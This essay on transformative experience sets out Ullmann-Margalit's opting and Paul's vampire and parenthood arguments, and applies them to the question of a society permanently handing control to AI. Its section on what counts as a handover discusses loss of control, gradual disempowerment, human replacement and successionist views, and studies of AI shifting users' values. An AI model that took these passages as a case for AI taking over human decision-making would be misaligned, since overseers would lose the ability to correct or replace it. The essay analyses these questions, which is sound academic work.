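# Choosing a future that changes our values: transformative experience and handing control to AI

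## Choosing by values that the choice will change

Some choices change what the chooser cares about, and so change the standard by which she will later judge the choice. Parenthood is the stock example. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, describe a couple, Anne and John, who are deciding whether to have a child. Anne now wants to keep travelling the world with John, but she thinks it quite likely that having a baby would make her prefer a settled life with the child. She should keep travelling if she goes by what she wants today, but have the baby if she goes by what she would want as a mother. Her decision will also settle which of these preferences she ends up with.

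The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit drew attention to such cases in a 2006 essay on "big decisions", and L.A. Paul's 2014 book, which opens with the choice of whether to become a vampire, made them widely debated. Both philosophers doubted that the standard theory of rational choice can guide such decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* surveys the many replies. Some philosophers think the theory can handle these decisions as it stands, while others would amend it.

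A whole society may face the same kind of choice. If humanity had the option of permanently handing the running of its affairs to AI systems, children born after the decision would form their values under whichever arrangement their parents had chosen, and might approve of the choice either way. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) extends Ullmann-Margalit's ideas from persons to groups that must pick a direction before they can fully know what it will come to mean. Ji writes about AI systems that advise people and institutions rather than govern them, but a group that handed over its government would know at least as little about what its choice would come to mean.

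### What the standard theory calculates

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants, starts from preferences. A preference compares options, so to prefer travelling to staying at home is to find travelling more desirable. Values are broader. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversation with a language model affects people, treats them as goals that hold across many situations and differ in relative importance. Anne's wish to spend next spring in Peru rather than at home is a preference, while the weight she gives to freedom over family is a value that influences many of her preferences.

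Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome, according to her own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how to assign these numbers with a choice of holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1. If she finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok gets 0.75. The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so one person's 0.75 can't be compared with another's without further assumptions. It is similarly doubtful whether one person's utilities can be compared before and after a deep change in what she wants.

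Most options have uncertain results. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is the option, o is each possible outcome, P is probability and U is utility. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent.

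| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take the umbrella. But suppose the chance of rain stays the same and her utilities change to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and unencumbered. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but carrying the umbrella is now a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best, instead of halfway. Taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

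The encyclopedia presents these two sets of utilities as two versions of the problem. Suppose instead that they belong to one walker at two times, because going out without an umbrella changes how much she minds the rain. Before the walk she has the first set, and taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility. If she takes it, she keeps those utilities and will still think she was right. If she leaves it, she comes home with the second set, which favors leaving it, so she will endorse that choice too. The formula uses a single utility function U and gives no rule for choosing between her two. She also cannot decide by comparing 5 with 4.4, because the two scales share no unit.

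The calculation assumes that one set of preferences holds before, during and after the choice, or at least that one set is the right one for scoring every outcome. For most purposes this assumption does no harm. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, gives the example of planning a week's groceries. Prices and stock vary but the shopper's tastes stay the same, so she doesn't need to consider whether buying a food will change how she judges it.

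Expected utility theory can also handle a change of preferences that the agent foresees, provided she has settled which preferences to score the outcomes by. The encyclopedia's example is Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. He would most like to hear them without being tied up and then sail home, but he predicts that their song will make him want to stay on their island forever. He therefore treats his future preference as one more fact about the world, like the weather, and has the crew tie him to the mast. The reasoning works because he scores both the humiliating voyage home and the life with the sirens by the preferences he has before the song. Few readers object, since the song acts like a spell and they aren't inclined to side with the enchanted man. But a mother's love for her child seems different from a spell, so if Anne took similar precautions against becoming someone who wants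 a family, many people would think she had begged the question.

### Preferences that the choice itself produces

Economists call preferences endogenous when the process under study helps produce them, and exogenous when they come from outside it. In a single decision, a change in preferences is endogenous if it depends on what the agent does. If Anne would tire of travel by forty whatever she chose, she could foresee the change and plan for it under either option. Her choice is difficult because one option would cause the change and the other probably would not.

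A change of this kind also differs from learning. Strohmaier and Messerli mention that someone might come to want to write a philosophy book after discovering a gap in the literature. That person already wanted to fill gaps and has now learned where one is. In a fundamental change of preference, the underlying wants change too. Ruth Chang's *Transformative Choices* distinguishes cases in which a later event, such as an experience, transforms the chooser from cases in which the act of choosing itself does. Anne's case is the first kind, since motherhood would change her. A vote to hand over power might be either kind, if the public debate and the commitment changed the voters before any AI system had governed anyone.

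Institutions have long changed people's preferences, though economists were slow to recognise it. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed evidence from experiments, anthropology and history that markets and other economic arrangements shape tastes, values and psychological dispositions. Almost two decades later, Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, judged that the profession had nearly caught up. She argued that this matters for policy because incentives can wear away people's intrinsic social motives, so predictions of an incentive's effect that hold those motives constant can be wrong. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* models people's attitudes to risk as depending on how much market risk they have lived with. In that model, a country's decision about how far to extend its markets partly determines how its citizens will feel about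 the result.

AI systems raise the same problem, because designers often train them to satisfy human preferences. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), existing techniques represent a person's preferences with a single fixed function, although real preferences change over time and the systems themselves can change them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* provides some experimental evidence of that influence. Participants talked through a dilemma with a language model whose instructions named no values and forbade it to recommend an action. Their stated priorities still shifted towards personal concerns, such as openness to change and self-enhancement, and away from social ones. The shift was temporary, so it supports only the conclusion that people can report different values after a conversation in which nobody argued for any.

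If an AI system had a lasting influence on what people want, that would undermine the usual test of its success, which is whether it satisfies their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that this test cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what they want and then supplied it. A designer could not avoid this influence by having the system serve only the preferences people hold now, because that also affects who they become. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on Paul's work to warn that a system which anchors its users to their present values may keep them from the experiences through which people grow.

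### Prudence, morality and mistaken values

So far Anne has considered only the prudential question of which life would be better for her. Other people also have claims on her. John has his own hopes, and she may have duties to a child who cannot be consulted about being born. These moral reasons can conflict with prudential ones, and utilities do not distinguish between the two. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, expected utility theory does not require selfish preferences, and someone who would rather die than let her child die can have coherent utilities. A high expected utility therefore shows that an option fits the chooser's preferences taken together, not that it is good for her or morally right.

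Strohmaier and Messerli report that Paul accepts that objective moral and prudential values are important in some decisions, but sets them aside in the cases that interest her, where people want to choose by what their lives would be like from the inside. This is a reasonable way to think about parenthood, but it fits handing control to AI badly, because most of the people affected would not be the ones choosing. A generation might gain ease and wealth by handing over power and wrong its grandchildren in doing so, or it might accept a loss to itself because it believed it owed them something better.

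Whether values can be correct or mistaken at all is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral and evaluative claims amount to. Decision theory in its usual form leaves it open, because the theory covers whether preferences are consistent, not whether they are worth having. Most decision theorists today read utility as a measure of what the agent prefers, whereas the philosopher John Broome reads it as a measure of what is objectively better. On the first reading, Anne's utilities change when she does, so she faces two standards. On Broome's, motherhood might change her opinion about family and travel without changing which life is better. She could then be wrong before the change or after it, and might have no way of finding out which. The question also matters for a society considering a handover. Unless values can be mistaken, people who welcome the handover can be called corrupted,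 and people who dread it merely prejudiced, only by the standards of one side or the other.

### What counts as a handover

A handover to AI is a lasting transfer to AI systems of the power to decide how society is run, whether or not humans continue to exist. This definition depends on the idea of control, which Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define as the ability to set attainable goals, reset them, and reliably achieve them. They stress that one can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A city that lets software time its traffic lights has given up a low-level decision, but it keeps higher-level control as long as its council can still give buses priority over cars or remove the software. Chin and colleagues also observe that disruption alone may be enough for humans to lose control without any AI system gaining it, a loss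 that would not count as a handover.

Everyday delegation therefore falls short of handing control to AI, even when it is extensive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) bases the test on whether humans keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "Handoff" more narrowly, for the delegation of AI research and development to AI agents inside the firms that build them. It divides this process into carrying out the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. At Anthropic, the company's own model, Claude, writes more than 90 per cent of the code that goes into the codebase. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people look at about 50 of them. People still set the broad direction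 of research and decide whether to release a model. The figures come from voluntary company reports and cover one industry, but they show how much work and checking an organisation can delegate while humans keep the largest decisions.

People can keep formal authority after they have lost control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of humans who nominally have authority over decisions but approve them by habit, and who are there mainly to take the blame. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "permanent disempowerment" for a condition in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. People could be alive and prosperous in that condition, and they could reach it without a coup or a vote. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a series of small and apparently sensible decisions, each of which saves time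 or money. Such a series might not correct itself, because, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues, economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation, and AI could remove that need.

Replacement goes further than loss of control, because humans no longer exist and AI systems carry on in their place. Successionists, writers who hold that AI should or may rightly take humanity's place, are prepared to accept this outcome. Loss of control does not entail replacement, although *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it could plausibly lead to human extinction. The difference matters for any appeal to how people will feel afterwards, because humans who have lost control can still be asked, whereas replacement leaves only AI systems to answer.

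People living after a handover to AI would know from experience what those deciding on it can only guess, so their approval looks like the best possible evidence that the handover was worth making. Their approval also seems to answer the complaint that one generation forced a future on others, since the others would be glad of it.

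## Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions: opting, converting and drifting

Even when the same person makes a choice and lives with the result, it is hard to say whether later approval can vindicate the choice. Ullmann-Margalit examined this simpler case in *Opting* (1984/85) and returned to it in *Big Decisions* (2006). Both essays begin by comparing decision theory to Newton's laws, which hold for middle-sized objects but fail for very small and very large ones. She suggested that decision theory similarly suits ordinary, medium-sized decisions, while the smallest and biggest may need separate treatment.

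Her example of a small decision is a guest taking one candy from a bowl of identical candies. The guest wants a candy but has no reason to take any particular one. In an earlier paper, she and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking, as distinct from choosing, which requires a reason. A decision counts as small when the chooser's preferences are symmetrical, however much is at stake. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) recalls a case from that paper in which a person may open one of two identical-looking doors, one of which hides a treasure. The doors have equal expected utility, so the person can rationally open either at random, even though their fortune depends on which one they open.

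A decision is big in Ullmann-Margalit's sense when it changes the person who will live with it, so an important decision is not necessarily a big one. Someone who puts her life savings into a house has a lot to lose, but if she will want the same things from a home in ten years, she can decide based on her present preferences.

### The marks of opting

Ullmann-Margalit called a big personal decision "opting" when it had four features. First, it is likely to transform the person's core, by which she meant their beliefs and utilities. Every choice changes us a little, and the changes add up as we age, so she reserved the word for a sharp break. The break must also come from the person's own choice, so a bereavement, a stock-market crash or conscription doesn't count as opting, even though it can transform someone just as deeply.

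Opting is also irrevocable. People can remedy most ordinary acts by apologising, paying compensation or retreating, but after opting, going back is impossible or prohibitively difficult. Ullmann-Margalit adds that because the opter's core has changed, it may not even make sense to speak of her going back on her own decision. She can wish for her old life, but only in the way anyone might wish to be someone else.

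The opter has to be aware of her situation, which means she believes that she has a genuine choice between at least two viable alternatives, and that the decision will affect her core and she will be unable to undo it.

The last mark is what Ullmann-Margalit calls the "shadow presence" of the rejected option. An opter's own account of her life includes the option she rejected, and she may measure her success against it, whereas a biographer can usually leave such alternatives out. In some cases, such as Anne's choice about having a child, the alternative is to carry on as before, although even that life may feel different once she has decided against a child. In others, both options are new, as when a gifted young person must become either a concert pianist or a mathematician and cannot stay as she is.

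### Converting and drifting

By removing one of the two beliefs at a time, Ullmann-Margalit arrived at two neighbouring kinds of change.

| | Believes she has a genuine choice | Believes the step is core-affecting and irrevocable |
|---|---|---|
| Opting | yes | yes |
| Converting | no | yes |
| Drifting | yes | no |

A convert knows that her life is about to change profoundly but feels that there is no other way. She also tends to condemn her former life as wrong or wicked, whereas an opter may still respect the life she turned down. Ullmann-Margalit expected reasons to guide opting but thought causes and psychological motives usually produce conversions, so she placed converting outside the study of decision making. A change of religion need not be a conversion in this sense. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler left Judaism for Christianity to remove an obstacle to their careers, and Ullmann-Margalit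 counted this as an ordinary decision or, at times, as something close to opting.

A drifter makes decisions that each seem small to him, and he discovers only in retrospect that together they settled the course of his life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described people becoming locked into marriages and careers through a series of minor commitments. They also reported a study of lawbreakers, many of whom had never decided on a life of crime. She also contrasts the fictional Effi Briest, who drifts into a brief affair that proves catastrophic, with Anna Karenina, who seems to opt for hers.

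These labels depend on how the person sees her own situation, so an observer may be unable to apply them. The person may also have a motive for misjudging her situation. Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find it hard to face a pure case of opting. Some pretend that a fateful first step is an ordinary one, which she regards as self-deception, and others dwell on one alternative until it seems inevitable. Someone's sincere report that she had no choice is therefore weak evidence that she converted. The table also allows for a person who sees neither a choice nor a turning point, a combination the essay doesn't name.

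### How well her examples fit

Ullmann-Margalit offered her examples tentatively and declined to analyse them. One is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. He agonised over a decision he knew was final, and any account of his later life would have to mention the throne. It is less clear whether his core changed. Ullmann-Margalit stresses that a new style or standard of living does not count as transformation, and Edward may have kept the values that made him want to abdicate.

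The socialist Zionist pioneers who went to Palestine in the 1920s fit that part of the definition better, because they went to become the "New Jews" of their ideals. But they already held those ideals before they left. If the move succeeded, they would have met their own earlier standards, and they need not have changed their minds about anything important. A decision can therefore have all four marks of opting without much conflict between old and new values.

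It is harder to classify Tolstoy, who went to live as a peasant among peasants, and the Apostles, who left their families and possessions to follow Jesus. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that they were converts. Tolstoy's harsh judgement of his earlier life supports her, since converts typically reject their past on moral grounds. For the Apostles, her distinction depends on whether they thought they could have stayed. The Gospels describe the first disciples leaving their nets at once, but include little about whether they thought they had a choice.

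### The argument that opting cannot be rational

One might expect people to be most rational when most is at stake. Ullmann-Margalit imagines an opter who does everything right. He collects the evidence, makes sure that his beliefs and desires are consistent, considers what he expects to be like afterwards, and takes the option that best satisfies his desires. She argues that the usual notion of rational choice still does not cover what he has done. Put together from the two versions, her argument runs as follows:

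1. A choice is rational if it is the best way to satisfy the chooser's desires given his beliefs, where the beliefs rest on adequate evidence and both sets are consistent.
2. Any verdict on a choice is therefore relative to a set of beliefs and desires, which she calls a rationality base.
3. Opting replaces the chooser's rationality base with another.
4. Before he chooses, he cannot know what the new base will be.
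5. Neither the old base nor the new one has the authority to decide whether the choice was rational.
6. So the usual notion of rational choice does not apply to opting.

The claim that opting replaces the rationality base needs some explanation, because people revise their beliefs and desires all the time. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three levels at which they might do so. At the top are the general rules of rationality, such as the rule to maximise expected utility, and an opter may keep all of these. At the bottom are particular probabilities and utilities. Decision theorists can handle many changes at this level, and she refers to the work of Richard Jeffrey, who showed how a change in one belief should spread to others. Suppose a glimpse of the sky changes a walker's probability of rain. Her new probability that the bus will be late is

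P′(late) = P′(rain) × P(late given rain) + P′(dry) × P(late given dry)

where P is her old probability and P′ her new one. If she thinks the bus has a 0.5 chance of being late in rain and 0.1 in dry weather, and rain goes from 0.6 to 0.8, then her probability of a late bus goes from 0.34 to 0.42. She can work this out because she still connects rain with buses as she did before.

A middle level, between these, is how a person arrives at such numbers, including what she notices and what she treats as evidence. Ullmann-Margalit thought that opting disturbs this level. So many beliefs and desires change at once, along with the connections between them, that nobody could calculate the new set from the old. She compared the change to a gestalt switch, as when a drawing of a vase suddenly looks like two faces.

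In 1984/85 Ullmann-Margalit relied mainly on ignorance. The opter must choose among rationality bases that he cannot know, while reasoning from within the "prison" of his present one. This argument is incomplete, because new standards may apply to everything he does afterwards, but it does not follow that no standard applies to the choice itself, which he made under the old ones. The 2006 version fills this gap by addressing that choice directly. In a passage that Ben-Menahem quotes, the choice "straddles two discontinuous personalities with two different rationality bases". *Big Decisions* calls these personalities Old Person and New Person. Ullmann-Margalit preferred the term "personality identity" to personal identity, which the philosopher Derek Parfit had written about. Her term allows that the opter is still the same man but has become a different sort of person.

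Ullmann-Margalit did not accuse opters of irrationality, since people can be irrational only when a rational course is open to them. She also noted that "rational" can mean optimal, reasonable, or merely not mad, and that her argument concerns only the first sense. She left open whether people can opt reasonably, perhaps by taking small reversible steps. Chang reports that in 2006 Ullmann-Margalit described the opter as making a leap of faith, which Chang takes to mean an arbitrary choice. On that reading, opting resembles picking on a grand scale, except that an opter may strongly prefer one option and lack only the assurance that the preference will outlast the choice, whereas the guest at the candy bowl has no preference between the candies.

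How people actually make big decisions is a separate, empirical question. When she wrote the earlier essay, Ullmann-Margalit had only heard of evidence that people take less care over big decisions than over ordinary ones. The notes to *Big Decisions* cite research on retirement planning and a report of four consumer-choice studies that found thorough deliberation is not always an advantage. Shopping is a medium decision by her definition, so the consumer studies provide little evidence about opting.

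### The man who feared becoming a boring parent

A footnote to *Big Decisions* gives the clearest case for her argument. Someone had told her of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had turned into the "boring type" once they became parents. Eventually he had a child, became boring in the way he had predicted, and was happy. Before becoming a parent, as Old Person, he did not want New Person's preferences, but as New Person he had them and approved of having them. She did not say whether he had opted rightly, and asked instead, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

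We can't tell from a second-hand anecdote how often parenthood has this effect, but the case helps separate two difficulties in the argument. Some opters do not know what they will value afterwards, and others know it well enough and dislike it. This man was in the second group. His friends had shown him what he would come to value, although the earlier essay had claimed that opters can hardly draw on other people's experience. Better forecasts would help the first group, but his forecast was already correct, and he still had to decide whether his present distaste or his future contentment should count.

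*Big Decisions* suggests that second-order preferences, meaning preferences about which preferences to have, are crucial to understanding the boring parent. A person torn between two sets of wants can often decide by asking which set she wants to have. *Aspiration summary* (2023), a reader's summary of a book by the philosopher Agnes Callard, mentions people who join a gym to acquire a taste for exercise or enter psychotherapy to become less anxious. By their present values, they already approve of the people they are trying to become. The boring parent's second-order preferences, however, changed along with his first-order ones, since Old Person wanted not to want a parent's life and New Person was glad to want it. Third-order preferences would help only if he had some that survived the change.

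Some of his preferences probably did survive. A man who has always wanted to be kind to the people who depend on him can judge both of his possible lives by that standard, both before and after having a child. This counts against the premise that opting replaces the whole rationality base. If enough of the old base remains, the chooser can reason from it. Ullmann-Margalit's argument applies in full only where the surviving preferences don't bear on the choice or the new ones outweigh them.

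### Objections from gradual change, criticism and welfare

Chang rejects the premise that neither base has authority. She points out that very few people keep the same utilities from youth to old age, and that the standard theory already has a rule for people whose utilities change, which is to choose by present preferences, informed by what they expect to prefer later. The forecast may itself change what a person wants now. Someone who learns that she would probably be ecstatic as a mother may become willing to take the risk. If she suspects that her happiness would be self-delusion, and she hates the thought of deluding herself, the forecast may put her off. On this view, a transformative decision changes a person's preferences as ordinary life does, but faster.

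As in the Ulysses case, the theory gives a definite answer because only Old Person decides, though he may decide generously. Chang presents the rule as a possible default principle and does not claim that the present self is the real one. This leaves open why New Person, who will have to live with the result, should accept the default.

If change is normally gradual, the bigness of a decision may also be a matter of degree. Hechtlinger, Leuker and Hertwig, in *The transformative potential of decisions*, propose that decisions vary in how far they can transform a person. Ullmann-Margalit could accept much of this, since she called opting a limiting case of ordinary decision. But then the doubt about whether big decisions can be made rationally should also come in degrees, and the usual theory of rational choice would still partly apply to a moderately transformative decision.

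Callard goes further and denies that the transformation happens in the decision. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, sets out a dilemma about people who try to acquire new values. If the new values are continuous with the old, the person is only working out what she already was. If they are discontinuous, it is hard to see the change as her own doing. A single leap from old values to new would be a discontinuous change. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, notes that Ullmann-Margalit and Paul both still picture the change as unfolding from one decision. On Callard's view, according to *Aspiration summary*, people spend a long time becoming parents. A woman who throws away her contraceptive pills has been learning about family life since childhood and will go on learning for years. She can also turn back at many points, although turning back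 gets harder as she goes on.

This is a more realistic picture of parenthood, and it weakens the claims of sharp discontinuity and irrevocability. But slow change can alter a person as much as sudden change. If the parent had become boring over five years, Old Person would have objected just as much to the result, and none of the intermediate versions of him would have had a better claim to settle the dispute.

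Ullmann-Margalit also argued in the 2006 paper that reasons always come from within some framework of beliefs and values, so no one can have reasons for choosing the framework itself, just as no one can justify deduction without using deduction. Ben-Menahem replies that a person's beliefs are not a deductive system built on axioms, and that people criticise their deepest commitments much as scientists criticise theories, by seeing where they lead. Those who became disillusioned with communism or with life on a kibbutz usually disliked the results first and questioned the foundations afterwards, using values they already had. This reply is convincing for people who leave a way of life because it has disappointed them, but less so for the boring parent, who had no such complaint about being childless and approved of a parent's life only after he was living it.

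*Deciding to Opt* (2023) argues that an opter should ask which option would make her life better, rather than use her preferences as the test. It lists pleasure, purpose and "psychological richness", a variety of experiences that may challenge one's values, as relevant. The boring parent seems to have chosen well in terms of pleasure, but he may not have in terms of richness if he settled into the routine he had feared. Someone has to decide how much each of these matters, and Old Person and New Person could easily disagree about that too.

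### Decisions taken in an official role

All these cases concern people choosing for themselves. In the 1984/85 essay, Ullmann-Margalit explicitly excludes big decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman going to war or a judge imposing a death sentence. Edward VIII held an office, but she is interested in what giving it up meant for his own life.

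She gives no reason for excluding official decisions, but much of her analysis would not fit them. Old Person and New Person are stages of a single life, so the person who chooses is also the one who changes, and the rejected option casts its shadow over that person's life. A statesman who starts a war may transform millions of people who had no part in the choice while his own beliefs and values stay the same. In that case he would not be opting by her definition, and he could weigh the war by stable preferences, as he would any medium decision. A government that handed control to AI would be making an official decision of the kind she excluded.

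A note in the later paper, *Big Decisions*, comes closer to such cases. It suggests that big decisions could also be studied from an institutional perspective, since marriage, for example, is rare in any one life but common across a population. Incentives might encourage young lawyers to work in legal services instead of corporate law. The people who designed those incentives would help determine what the lawyers came to value, without having to opt for anything themselves.

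## Paul's argument that transformative choices cannot be made rationally in the usual way

Ullmann-Margalit argued that an opter cannot know what he will come to believe and want. L.A. Paul's argument begins with a narrower kind of ignorance, not knowing what a new experience will be like. Her best-known example is a one-time chance to become a vampire. In OUPblog's *Vampires and life decisions*, one painless bite permanently brings intense new sense experiences, immortal strength and speed, and good looks in any outfit. A vampire also has to avoid sunlight, sleep in a coffin and drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. In her Edge talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul adds that the chooser's friends and relatives have all become vampires already and say it is the best thing ever.

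The chooser cannot decide by imagining herself as a vampire, because she has never had a vampire's senses and cannot tell what her friends are so excited about. She also cannot predict what her tastes would be as a vampire. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) quotes a passage from Paul's 2014 book, *Transformative Experience*, about a new vampire who finds chicken blood disgusting and craves human blood, although vampire society frowns on drinking it.

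Nobody has to make this choice, but Paul thinks that people deciding whether to have a child are in much the same position. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) describes someone who has the health, money and personal circumstances to become a parent and who follows the usual advice. She thinks carefully about what it would be like for her to have a child or stay childless, then chooses the life that seems better. Paul argues that this way of deciding cannot be rational, whichever option she picks.

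### Epistemic and personal transformation

Paul models the chooser's ignorance on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and vision from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. Jackson used the case to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but Paul does not need that conclusion. She needs only the claim that Mary could not have gained this knowledge inside the room, whether it is a new fact, a new ability or a new way of knowing an old fact.

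An experience is epistemically transformative when the person having it learns what that kind of experience is like and could not have learned this any other way. Before Mary leaves her black-and-white room, she doesn't know whether seeing red will delight or frighten her. Even if she somehow knew it would frighten her, she would not know how intense the fear would be.

Personal transformation is a change in someone's core preferences, aims or way of seeing the world, similar to the change Ullmann-Margalit described. Epistemic and personal transformation can each happen without the other. Paul borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who had never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, and thought he could only learn what it tasted like by trying it. A first taste of Vegemite transforms people epistemically but rarely personally.

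A transformative experience, in Paul's full sense, both teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it and changes her core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child is such an experience for most people. New parents see and touch their newborn and go through exhaustion and strong emotion, and both mothers and fathers undergo hormonal changes. She allows that parenthood leaves some people's core preferences unchanged, but thinks nobody can tell in advance whether they will be one of those people.

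### The premises

Paul added a point about authenticity in the 2014 book. With that included, her argument runs as follows:

1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person must give the possible outcomes of her options at least approximate values, and then take the option with the highest expected utility.
2. In a choice such as whether to have a child, the value of an outcome for the chooser depends largely on what it would be like for her to live it.
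3. If the outcome is epistemically transformative, she cannot know beforehand what it would be like.
4. If she does not know what it would be like, she cannot work out what value it would have for her.
5. If she borrows a value from other people's reports instead, her choice is not authentic, because she has not made it from her own point of view.
6. So she cannot rationally and authentically choose such an outcome, or reject it, on the basis of what it would be like.

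For the first premise, Paul accepts that ordinary people estimate values and that a rough estimate is good enough, but she claims that a prospective parent does not have even that. Suppose Anne gives a childless life of travel a utility of 5, and thinks parenthood is equally likely to go well or badly. If going well is worth 10 to her and going badly is worth 2, having a child has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so she should have one. If they are worth 7 and 1, the expected utility is 4, so she should not. Even if she knew the probabilities exactly, she could not tell whether to have a child without at least a rough idea of these values. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) describes the missing value as a hole in the chooser's model of her decision.

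Decision theorists also have rules for people who do not know the probabilities. Someone using maximin takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while maximax favors the option whose best outcome is best. Paul replies that these rules still require values for the outcomes. A cautious diner in the Midwest can order the steak instead of the unusual seafood dish because she has eaten good and bad seafood before and can rank the possible results. A visitor to Australia who has tasted nothing like Vegemite cannot rank them this way. She can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes, but she does not know how much she would enjoy the one or dislike the other.

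The conclusion applies to staying childless as much as to having a child, because someone who rejects parenthood because of how it would feel needs the same missing value. Paul also accepts that someone's deep sadness at being unable to have a child is not a rational response if it comes from the thought that parenthood would have been the best experience for them. She expects some readers to find this offensive, and adds that the sadness need not be wrong, blameworthy or unreasonable.

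Some critics doubt the first premise's account of decision theory. Villiger (2024), in a survey also called *Transformative Experience*, points out that Paul treats utilities as real mental states that people consult when they deliberate. Many economists instead treat a utility function as a summary of consistent preferences. On their view, a couple who prefer to have a child can rationally do so if their preferences satisfy the theory's axioms, even if they haven't first consulted a utility for having one. This is a fair account of what the theory requires, but it is little help to Anne, who is still trying to form a preference.

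Dougherty and colleagues object that the argument would imply that almost no decision is rational. Suppose Mary has escaped from her room and someone asks her on a date, which has a 1 per cent chance of eventually making her a parent. The expected utility of accepting includes the term 0.01 × U(parenthood), so if she cannot estimate U(parenthood), she cannot estimate the total. The same problem would arise for almost any decision, because almost any decision might lead to some new kind of experience. They note that Paul has since limited her claim to high-stakes choices. That restriction is sensible, but it seems to concede that people can manage with a rough guess when an unfamiliar outcome is unlikely or unimportant. Paul then has to explain why a rough guess is useless when the same outcome is the main thing at stake.

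### Deciding on other grounds

The second premise, that the value of the outcome depends largely on what it would be like, does not hold for everyone. In *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, Krishnamurthy imagines one of the last two members of a dying culture, who feels obliged to keep it alive, and someone who adopts because she believes she owes help to the destitute. Either might honestly say that her own experience of parenthood does not matter. In an online reply that Krishnamurthy quotes, Paul grants that such people can decide rationally but says this is not the usual way to decide to have children. Krishnamurthy answers that some people do decide this way, and that an uncommon way of deciding can still be rational.

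Most prospective parents care about both their duties and what parenthood will be like for them. Paul argues that for these people, the unknown value of the experience could outweigh the values they do know. Anne might know that giving her parents a grandchild is worth 3 units of utility to her, but not whether the experience of motherhood would add 20 or subtract 20. This argument is convincing only if the experience could be extremely good or bad compared with everything else she cares about. In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson use the term "texture fetishists" for people whose utilities depend very largely on how an outcome feels from the inside. The term does not apply to someone who mainly wants to raise a decent person and would put up with a good deal of misery to do it.

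McKinnon (2015), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a different sort of case. Many trans people suffer from severe depression and are at risk of suicide before they transition. A person in that position may not know what life after transition will be like, but the alternative is so bad that she can rationally choose to transition anyway. In terms of expected utility, if staying as she is ranks near the bottom of her scale, she needs only a reasonable belief that the unknown life would probably rank higher.

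Paul replies that people who reason like this are not choosing based on what the new experience will be like. But they are choosing based on their own experience of how bad their present life is. McKinnon's argument therefore shows that someone can rationally choose a transformative experience for reasons drawn from her own experience, though it doesn't apply to Anne, who likes her present life.

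Psychologists have begun to study what people rely on in such decisions. *How the Evaluability Bias Shapes Transformative Decisions* (Zoh, Paul and Crockett, 2024) is about the tendency to give more weight to features that are easy to evaluate. This bears on the second premise. A couple can easily compare the cost of childcare with their income, and they may talk about little else, even if they care more about what family life would be like. If the bias is strong, evidence that people rely on practical considerations in big decisions would not show that those considerations matter most to them.

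### Similar experiences and imagination

Critics have objected most directly to the claim that a childless person cannot know what parenthood is like. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, offers herself as a counterexample. She has sometimes felt like a parent towards her sister, who is seven years younger. She had also watched a close friend with a new baby and had loved that baby herself. When her own child was born, she felt a new kind of joy, but she had known that she would, and loving her child felt much as she had imagined.

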